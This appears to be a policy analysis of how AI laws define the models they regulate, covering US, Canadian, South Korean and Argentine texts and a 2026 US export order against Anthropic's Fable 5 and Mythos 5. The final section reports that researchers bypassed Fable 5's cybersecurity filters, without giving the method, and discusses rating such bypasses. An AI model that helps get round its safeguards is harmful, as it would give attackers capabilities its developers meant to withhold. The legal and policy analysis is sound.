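Agencies can usually change a regulation more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, and they can hire specialists. *Legal Considerations* cites American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, which used a cutoff in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to revise the cutoff repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

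But federal agencies can be slow. They must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them and issue a final rule, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of an important rule typically adds several more months. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay, much longer than the usual 30 to 60 days, would add to this. A federal revision might therefore take as long as a California statute based on the department's advice, if California's legislators acted promptly.

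American courts also limit how far a federal agency can redefine the scope of a statute. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, they had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with an energy-efficiency law on "small electric motors". The Department of Energy read the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower, while manufacturers argued for a limit of 1. In 2011 a court accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. A court today would decide for itself which reading fits the statute better.

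Congress can avoid most of this problem by stating clearly what the agency may change. The FRONTIER Act does so for its thresholds, so a court would probably uphold a regulation that raised the cutoff to 10^27 FLOP. But the agency would find it very difficult to lower the cutoff or add a capability test, because the bill gives it no power to do either.

A broader grant of power would carry its own legal risk. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical law letting the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. If the department used a compute cutoff for ten years and then added a capability test to cover a new kind of efficient model, a sceptical court might rule that Congress had not authorised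 so large a change. These doctrines restrict federal agencies, so they would not have applied directly to SB 1047's board.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, identify three common worries about letting officials update a definition: sudden changes, overreach, and agencies that lack staff or knowledge. They suggest regularly scheduled reviews, access to outside experts, and a clause limiting what updates may do. For example, a law could allow officials to add only models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. Arnold and Bernardo also favour an exemption process that would let a model leave the strict class if it had caused no relevant harm after months of use.

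Limited delegation of this kind seems better than advice alone or a power to change the rule in only one direction. Officials could respond to dangerous models below the cutoff as well as harmless ones above it, while developers would know how far the rule could change. Advice is still valuable for larger changes, such as abandoning compute as the measure, which elected legislators should probably decide.

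### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A legislature could avoid much of the difficulty of defining a dangerous model by regulating the companies most likely to build one. The best argument for this approach is that many safety measures apply to a whole company. A developer protects its computers, supervises its staff and decides how to use unreleased models across all its projects. It may also release many versions of a model each year, distil large models into small ones and improve them after training. If the law covers the company, officials do not have to decide whether each version is a new model or add up its compute.

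Companies are also easier to identify than models. Auditors can check a company's revenue and spending, and a company normally knows its approximate size before it starts a training run. The FRONTIER Act already focuses partly on companies, since its outside assessors would examine a very large developer's governance, monitoring and internal use of models. But this would apply only to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute cutoff.

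The main objection to thresholds based on developer size is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can produce influential and potentially risky models. They add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may themselves count as small by conventional measures such as headcount. A general size threshold could also cover a huge company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Arnold and Bernardo also prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

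Counting only spending on AI, as the FRONTIER Act does, largely solves the problem of the huge company that is only experimenting. But a small company whose efficient method kept its model below a compute threshold could stay below a spending threshold for the same reason. A law based only on the developer would also need a rule for companies that obtain a powerful model without paying to train it, for example by downloading an open model and removing its safeguards.

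## Leaving the definition to a minister or agency: Canada, South Korea and Argentina

The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise a number set by Congress, while three other texts let the executive decide what the rules cover. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) left its central definition to future regulations, and the bill died before anyone had written them. South Korea's AI Basic Act lists the fields it covers and lets a company ask the science minister whether its product counts. A bill in Argentina would let a new national agency classify individual models.

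The texts also differ in what they classify. An AI system is a working product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and may contain a model that another company trained. The table includes a second Canadian bill, C-34, which covers some of the same subjects as AIDA.

| Text | What it classifies | Who decides | Criteria in the text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AIDA (2022 version) | AI systems | The cabinet, by regulation | None | Died in January 2025 |
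| Canada, Bill C-34 | Online services, including chatbots | The cabinet, by regulation or designation | Number of users, or significant risk of harm | In committee |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI systems | The operator first, then the science minister on request | Field of use, and effect on life, safety or rights | In force |
| Argentina, Pagano bill | General-purpose models | A new national AI agency | Training compute, registered users or parameters | Not enacted |

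### Canada's missing definition

The Canadian government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The bill defined a "high-impact system" only as an AI system that met criteria to be set in regulations. Anyone responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, monitor the results, publish a plain description of the system and notify the minister of material harm. A company that broke these duties could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

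Members of Parliament therefore had to consider the duties and fines without knowing whether they would apply to hospital software, chatbots or film recommendations. Companies didn't know either, since each would have had to assess its own system against criteria that did not yet exist.

The bill did not require the cabinet to consult anyone about the criteria, although Canadian governments normally publish draft regulations for comment. It also provided no appeal on whether a system was high-impact, but a company could have asked the Federal Court to review a regulation or an order against it. Parliament's check would have been a committee of both houses that examines regulations after the government makes them. The committee can propose revoking a regulation, but it looks mainly at legality and drafting, so it would probably not have reconsidered which systems deserved strict rules.

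Civil-society groups, legal academics and opposition politicians attacked this arrangement. Many of them also objected that the minister responsible for enforcing the law had the job of promoting the AI industry. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, responded in the autumn of 2023 by proposing amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system:

- systems that make or inform decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal;
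- systems that help decide whether a person receives a service, and at what price;
- systems that use biometric data to identify people or assess their behaviour or state of mind;
- systems that moderate or rank content on search engines and social media;
- systems used in health care and emergency services;
- systems that courts and tribunals use in decisions about individuals;
- systems that help police officers exercise their powers.

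The cabinet could have changed the list later by regulation. The amendments also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems, the category that includes chatbots.

The list resolved much of the complaint about scope but gave critics a new argument. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member of Parliament, said that the government had failed to define the highest level of harm well because "the minister has already had to revise the definition", according to openparliament.ca. Perkins also asked whether only the highest harms mattered, given that less dangerous AI affects people too. The first criticism is a little unfair, since critics had asked for a definition, but it suggests that the government could have put a list in the original bill.

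A House of Commons committee was still working through Bill C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends a session, and government bills that have not passed normally lapse, so AIDA lapsed without a vote on its final text.

### A partial successor for chatbots

Canada has no general replacement for AIDA. In June 2026 the government published an AI strategy and introduced bills on social media and privacy (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). The social media bill, C-34, is the closest to a successor because it also regulates chatbots. Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced it on 10 June, according to the official record of the bill (Parliament of Canada, 2026, *Safe Social Media Act*).

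Bill C-34 regulates services and gives duties to their operators. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) explains that a chatbot service meets the definition only if it is open to the public, holds human-like conversations and can simulate a lasting relationship. The operator of a regulated chatbot would have to reduce the risk of harmful content, interrupt conversations about suicide or violence and refer the user to help, and prevent the chatbot from posing as a human or a licensed professional. A powerful model that a company uses only internally, or sells only as a component for other firms' software, would fall outside the definition. If two companies built chatbots on the same model, the bill might cover only one of them.

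Like AIDA, C-34 leaves key details to regulations. It covers a chatbot service if the service has at least as many users as regulations will set, or if the cabinet designates it. The cabinet can designate a service with fewer users if it poses a significant risk of harm to individuals, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. Regulations can also exempt AI systems that serve only specified purposes. Osler concludes that nobody will know the law's precise scope until draft regulations appear.

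The bill still improves on the 2022 text of AIDA, because legislators can see which kinds of service it covers and what risk justifies a designation, though not the number of users. It also creates a Digital Safety Commission. The commission and the cabinet would both make regulations, and the commission would have to publish its own in draft first, as an analysis on Mondaq notes. A company could probably challenge a cabinet designation in the Federal Court, as under AIDA.

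The old argument nevertheless returned in the October 2026 House debate, when one member defended the gaps by claiming that a bill that settled every issue would run to 1,500 pages. Geist (2026) calls that claim implausible in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada welcomed the bill as a first step but said that its effectiveness would depend heavily on the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Miller defended the bill before the House heritage committee in late November, and MediaPolicy.ca (2026) expects changes to it in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*.

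### South Korea's confirmation procedure

South Korea's National Assembly put much more of the definition in the statute. Under the AI Basic Act, a system is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and its use falls within a listed field. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* counts ten such fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear power, transport, criminal investigation, recruitment and loan screening. Under the Act, a presidential decree, which is a regulation that the cabinet approves, can add other fields.

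Many cases will still be unclear. A hospital might use one program to recommend drug doses and another to book appointments. Both operate in health care, but only the first obviously endangers patients. For such cases the Act has a confirmation procedure:

1. The operator assesses its own system before deployment. If necessary, it can then ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to assess the system, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative, who is responsible for making the request, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.
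2. The ministry considers the field of use, the severity of the risk and the possible effect on fundamental rights.
3. The minister can ask an expert committee for advice.
4. The ministry notifies the operator of the result. The draft Enforcement Decree of November 2025 gave it 30 days, The Asia Business Daily reported.

The expert committee has a smaller role than the EU's scientific panel, since it advises on cases that operators submit and cannot raise an alert about other systems. The minister does not have to consult it and makes the final decision. The committee's advice should be most useful where the ministry lacks specialist knowledge, such as nuclear safety. For easier cases, the ministry has published a guideline with criteria and examples for each field, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

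An operator of a high-impact system must be able to explain its results and the main criteria behind them, summarise its training data, protect users, allow human intervention and document its safety measures. The operator must also try to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

#### A separate duty based on computation

The Act also imposes a safety duty based on training compute. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree applied this duty to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and also met criteria published by the science minister. The minister had to consider the state of the technology and the degree of risk when setting these criteria. The minister could therefore use them to exempt systems at or above the cutoff, but not to extend the duty to systems below it.

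A system can easily fall into one category and not the other. A loan-scoring program might need only a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP to train and still be high-impact, because it affects whether people can borrow. A general chatbot trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP might be subject to the computation-based duty without being high-impact, unless somebody used it in a listed field. The confirmation procedure covers only high-impact status, so it does little to find an efficient but dangerous general-purpose model, which could fall below the cutoff and have no particular use in a listed field.

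#### Objections and early practice

Industry and civil society both criticised South Korea's draft rules. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, listed the process for identifying high-impact systems among its serious concerns and asked for more precise definitions. Civil-society groups thought the category too narrow and called the regulation "virtually non-existent". After 40 days of public comment, the ministry named the confirmation procedure as one of five issues that drew significant comment and requests for changes, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025).

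The government issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, and both the decree and the Act took effect the next day, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Companies had seen the drafts but had one day to read the final text. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* calls the country's preparations during 2025 insufficient. However, the ministry promised at least a year of guidance before it imposed any fines, The Asia Business Daily reported.

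There is little evidence in English so far about how the procedure works in practice, such as how many operators have asked for confirmation or how often the ministry has disagreed with them. The first year is a weak test because, during the guidance period, an operator that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact faces no immediate fine and so has less reason to ask. Operators might also avoid asking later, because confirmation that a system is high-impact would remove any doubt about their duties. The ministry can partly correct for this by using its power under the Act to investigate suspected violations and complaints.

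A confirmation concerns one company's product, and the ministry does not have to consult the public about it. Korean administrative law generally requires agencies to give reasons for decisions that bind a particular party, and lets that party bring an administrative appeal or sue. An operator that disagreed with the minister could probably do either if the confirmation counted as a binding decision. The National Assembly does not vote on individual confirmations. It can review a presidential decree and tell the government that the decree departs from the statute, but only a new law or a court could override the decree.

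### Argentina's proposed AI agency

The Argentine bill is the only one of these texts that would let officials classify a general-purpose model directly. Deputy Marcela Pagano sponsors the bill, the *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* (National Law on Sovereign Artificial Intelligence), in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies. The published text has no filing date, but it cites the EU's AI Act by its official number, so it cannot be older than mid-2024. There is no public sign that a committee has approved it. Competing bills in the same chamber include the *Régimen jurídico aplicable para el uso responsable de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), on the responsible use of AI.

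Pagano's explanatory note says that the rules for models with systemic risk draw on the EU's AI Act. A model would fall into this class if it had "high-impact capabilities" according to suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the new National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA) classified it in a resolution giving its reasons. ANIA would consider the model's training compute, registered users or parameters. These criteria are a shorter version of the list in Annex XIII of the AI Act.

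The bill would give ANIA more freedom than the European Commission has. ANIA would not have to find that a model was equivalent to the most advanced ones, and the word "or" in the bill suggests that meeting one of the three criteria would be enough. Under that reading, ANIA could classify Kimi K2 on its parameter count alone, although that model is well below the EU's compute cutoff.

The bill sets no figure for any of the criteria and does not say whether ANIA should count users in Argentina or worldwide. It also omits the EU's presumption based on compute. A developer would therefore have no number to help it predict whether its model would be designated, unless ANIA published one.

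The duties that follow from classification largely copy the AI Act's, with a deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents to ANIA.

#### Safeguards for systems but not for models

The bill restricts ANIA much more tightly in a separate category, high-risk AI systems, which are classified by their use. To update the list of high-risk systems, ANIA would have to obtain an opinion from an advisory council, consult the public for 60 days, and report on whether the change was necessary and proportionate. It would then have to publish the new list at least 90 days before it took effect. For classifying a model, the bill expressly requires only a reasoned resolution.

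Two general provisions might fill part of the gap. ANIA must hold a public consultation before any "high-impact" regulation, and must analyse the costs, benefits and alternatives of any general rule that imposes substantial obligations. If it set a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP for all models, both provisions would probably apply. If it classified a single named model, it could argue that neither applied because the decision was an individual one.

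Under Argentina's bill, ANIA must give a company at least 30 days to defend itself before imposing a sanction. The company then has 10 days to ask ANIA to reconsider, and 30 days from the final decision to go to the federal administrative courts. But the bill mentions no hearing or appeal for a provider that objects to the classification of its model, and no procedure for removing a model from the class. The provider could probably use Argentina's general law on administrative procedure, but it would be safer to include these rights in the bill.

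ANIA's structure would give it some protection from political pressure. It would operate under the office of the president's chief of cabinet, but would have technical independence and a five-member board. A public competition would select two directors, the president would appoint one, and each chamber of Congress would choose one by a two-thirds majority. Directors would serve six-year terms, and the government could not remove them simply because it disliked a decision. Politicians could have removed members of SB 1047's expert board for that reason.

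Congress would have little control after choosing its two directors. ANIA would report to Congress every year, carry out a full review every three years and present both at public hearings. Congress could also demand special reports, but it would need to pass a new law to reverse a classification.

A provider might also object under Article 76 of Argentina's constitution, which generally bars Congress from delegating lawmaking to the executive, except on matters of administration or public emergency, for a fixed period and on terms that Congress sets. Choosing models under statutory criteria may count as ordinary administration. But the bill sets no figures and does not require ANIA to find a particular level of danger, so a court might decide that Congress left too much of the choice to the agency.

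### Approving a law whose scope is unwritten

AIDA's history is a strong argument for delegation. The Canadian government introduced the bill five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a list of high-impact systems written then might well have omitted general-purpose chatbots. Under an act that left the list to regulation, the cabinet could have added them, or removed a class that turned out to be harmless, without a new bill.

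But delegation is often slow at first because officials have to write the rules before they can revise them. In 2023 the Canadian government expected that consulting on and preparing regulations would take about two years after AIDA passed. Under C-34, the government would first have to appoint the members of the Digital Safety Commission and set up its office. South Korea took nearly 13 months from the passage of its Act in December 2024 to the final decree. Argentina's bill would allow 180 days to establish ANIA, and a temporary body that could not issue final regulations would act in its place until then.

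Legislatures can also act quickly. South Korea's National Assembly amended the AI Basic Act in January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, while the government took until 20 July to add the details to the decree. This weakens the claim that only officials can keep a law up to date. However, the amendments mostly concerned institutions and support for AI development, so they do not show that the Assembly could have redefined high-impact AI as quickly.

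The objection that legislators cannot see a law's scope is partly about democracy. They have to judge whether the law's benefits justify its costs, and both depend on how many companies it covers and which ones. The 2022 version of AIDA made this almost impossible because it set the maximum fines but left the class of systems undefined. Regulations can supply the definition later, but the legislators who approved the fines may never vote on it. An undefined class also encourages lobbying out of public view, since a company that persuades officials to change one criterion can escape the whole law.

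The objection is much weaker against South Korea's Act. Its legislators could see that the Act was likely to cover a loan-screening program but not a video game, even though they left borderline cases to the minister. The Korean list is also evidence against the Canadian claim that more detail would require an enormous bill, since a legislature can name ten fields of use in a few lines. Argentina's bill is closer to AIDA than it first appears, because the three things it lists for ANIA to consider have no figures attached and so exclude almost no widely used model.

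A list of uses is harder to write for general-purpose models because their uses are varied. For these models, a legislature could instead set a cutoff and let officials make reasoned exceptions within stated limits. It could also keep a veto over changes to the general criteria, as the European Parliament and the Council have over delegated acts in the EU. None of the Canadian, Korean or Argentine texts includes such a veto. Even without one, a government could publish draft regulations alongside its bill so that legislators could see its initial definition before they voted.

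Full consultation would be too slow for some individual models. If Argentina applied its procedure for high-risk systems to models, the 60-day consultation and 90-day notice would add at least five months, during which a dangerous model could spread widely. A provisional classification followed by a prompt hearing, as with the FRONTIER Act's suspension orders, is the better safeguard in such a case.

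## The US Commerce Department's order against two named models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models by name, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It held no hearing and published no criteria. Congress had not given it the power to designate dangerous models, so it used export law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic, the developer, had released both models three days earlier. By midnight the company had switched them off for every customer, including Americans.

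### Three days from release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company offered Fable 5 to the public with filters that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for a small group of trusted partners who use it for cyberdefence.

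Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do some security work that its filters should have blocked. Officials learned of their report and contacted Anthropic on 12 June. Accounts of the calls differ. A source familiar with Anthropic says in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously heard of a national security threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blames the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to Anthropic says in the same article that officials gave no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

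The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

An individual is a foreign person, roughly, if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's offices as well as to a customer in Canada.

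US citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people register for such services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Foreigners could therefore have used any service that stayed open to Americans, so Anthropic closed it to everyone.

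### What an is-informed letter does

Most export controls rely on a public list, in which an exporter looks up its product's classification number to see whether it needs a licence for a particular country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can also require a licence without relying on the list, by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter that names the item. The requirement takes effect without public comment, and the government normally keeps the letter private.

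Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign customer. It was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

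Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in China, Russia or several other countries.
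- **Emerging technology.** Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It can use interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence.

An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

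Officials review licence applications under the first ground with "a presumption of denial", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, so a licence was not a realistic solution for Anthropic. The company, which was preparing to go public, negotiated with the government instead.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original order despite its stronger safeguards, probably because anybody could sign up for it, whereas the government could approve each organisation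 that used Mythos 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 returned only for selected organisations, as before. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a company suing over the order, but its description follows the letter closely.

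Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon reported more than 99% of the time, but also rejects more harmless programming requests. The Commerce Department's own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after this change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

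### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that the letter contained no facts to show why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic told reporters that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations, and that the company already prohibits use from within China.

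Officials gave more detail outside the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe CAISI's findings.

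Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed nothing unusual. It gave the most serious task in Amazon's report to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight completed it. On that evidence, a foreign intelligence service could already get most of what the order withheld from other models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

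Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it doesn't fully address the government's concern. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. Officials could reasonably have worried that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. The public can't tell whether they had evidence of this or only suspected it.

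### Is answering a prompt an export?

Customers use Fable 5 by sending prompts to servers and receiving answers, and they never receive a copy of the model's weights (its trained parameters). Export law has traditionally dealt with possession, but Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

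A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS also published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

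Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. An unfinished bill is weak evidence of what an existing statute means, but the bureau's own opinions are stronger evidence.

The department has three possible replies, and each has a weakness:

- **Distillation.** A foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. However, Harvard Law Review observes that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations still do not count sharing the finished program as a deemed export.
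- **Dangerous answers.** Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item such as a hacking tool. This would avoid the argument over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify a control on those answers, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model.
- **Weights.** Sending the weights to a foreign person probably is an export. But only some of Anthropic's employees handle them, so this argument would leave nearly all customers free to use the model.

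The department's best legal argument therefore supports only a small part of its order.

### Controlling a model that is on no list

The department may not have needed to put the models on its control list first, because Section 744.22(b) applies to "any item subject to" the regulations, including unlisted items. But the models must still be subject to the regulations, and Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A Biden administration rule created a list entry for weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration has not enforced it.

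Anthropic might have claimed an exemption for software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review considers this plausible, although the exemption seems a poor fit for a model that the public could use but not download.

A further problem is that section 744.22(b) concerns "specific exports" and a short list of countries, while the order covered the whole world. The department could answer that a front company anywhere might pass its access on to Russian or Chinese intelligence, and that the section expressly covers diversion. That is a reasonable argument for checking customers more closely, but a weaker one for cutting off every Canadian hospital and Japanese bank.

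The emerging-technology power faces a different objection. Under the U.S. Code, it applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires several departments to identify the technology together through a "regular, ongoing" process that includes a public comment period. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required steps. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains 12 questions, mostly about standards and evidence. Kessler later testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require it.

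The statute gives some support to Kessler's position because it lists informing a person as an example of an interim control. The department could argue that "interim" means before the full process is complete. The more natural reading is that officials must first identify the technology and may then control it temporarily while they write a permanent rule.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a more conventional approach in future by defining the technical features that concern it and publishing a temporary listing under a holding category, 0Y521. Every developer could then compare its own model with the listing.

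### The limits of court review

A company can normally challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported. But Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from that act's rules on public comment and, with narrow exceptions, from its rules on judicial review. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to win by showing that officials misjudged the evidence.

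BIS's rules also generally allow an appeal to the under secretary who heads the bureau, but an appeal would have been of little use here because the under secretary's superior signed the letter.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on the order.

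Even a longer case might have revealed little to the companies involved, because a 2020 rule that Global Compliance News describes allows the government to give classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the evidence concerns ways to attack computer systems, but a short order that depends on secret evidence can cause harm and expire before anyone outside the government has tested the reasons for it.

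### Speed and its price

Export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The argument is that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, it is more cautious to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. A mistaken shutdown is partly reversible because a company can switch a hosted model back on, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid.

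Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the risks were real and that any government would find such new technology hard to regulate. But he called the action ad hoc and said it mattered whether the problem needed fixing within half a day or could have waited for more discussion. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. New evidence can justify reversing an approval, but the earlier approval makes a 90-minute deadline harder to defend without an explanation.

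The shutdown also harmed security, because the trusted partners lost a tool they were using to protect their systems. The department needed to act quickly on 12 June, but it then had 18 days to publish a summary of its reasons with the technical details removed, and it did not do so.

This silence left open the possibility that officials were punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but Just Security found it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. Without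 a published standard, the government could not easily show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that this order met none of those conditions.

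### Flexibility, predictability and legitimacy

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so any measure of parameters, data or training compute would give the same result for both. The order was flexible enough for the Commerce Department to respond to a weakness in one version's safeguards and later release the other version to approved users. The department could also act within days of learning about the problem. But export law gave the department no control over Americans who might misuse the models, or over a Chinese model already available abroad that could do the same tasks.

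The order was almost entirely unpredictable. Anthropic could not have worked out from any published rule that a partial bypass would lead to a worldwide licence requirement, and its competitors could not tell whether the same might happen to them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order, but developers cannot tell from that warning how secure a model has to be. Customers had no warning of the order, and Spencer Fane now advises them to write contracts that provide for the sudden loss of a model.

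Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since proposed a scale that could supply part of the missing standard. It would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could discover it. If the government adopted something similar, it could announce in advance which scores would justify a suspension. Developers should not set that cutoff alone, because they lose money whenever officials suspend a model.

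The order does poorly on legitimacy. The department relied on two real statutory powers but stretched both. It told Anthropic the category of risk but not the supporting facts, which the law gave the company little chance to contest.

### Which faults come from export law

A statute written for AI models would avoid several of these problems. Export law made nationality the test, so a concern about foreign intelligence services ended with Americans losing access. A better statute could let officials order a company to repair a particular safeguard, or suspend a model for all users if nothing less would work. It would also remove the argument over whether a chatbot's answer is an export, and it could provide a prompt hearing and ordinary court review. The FRONTIER Act's proposed suspension power would do much of this. The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, was one of the four House members who sent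 Lutnick questions in June.

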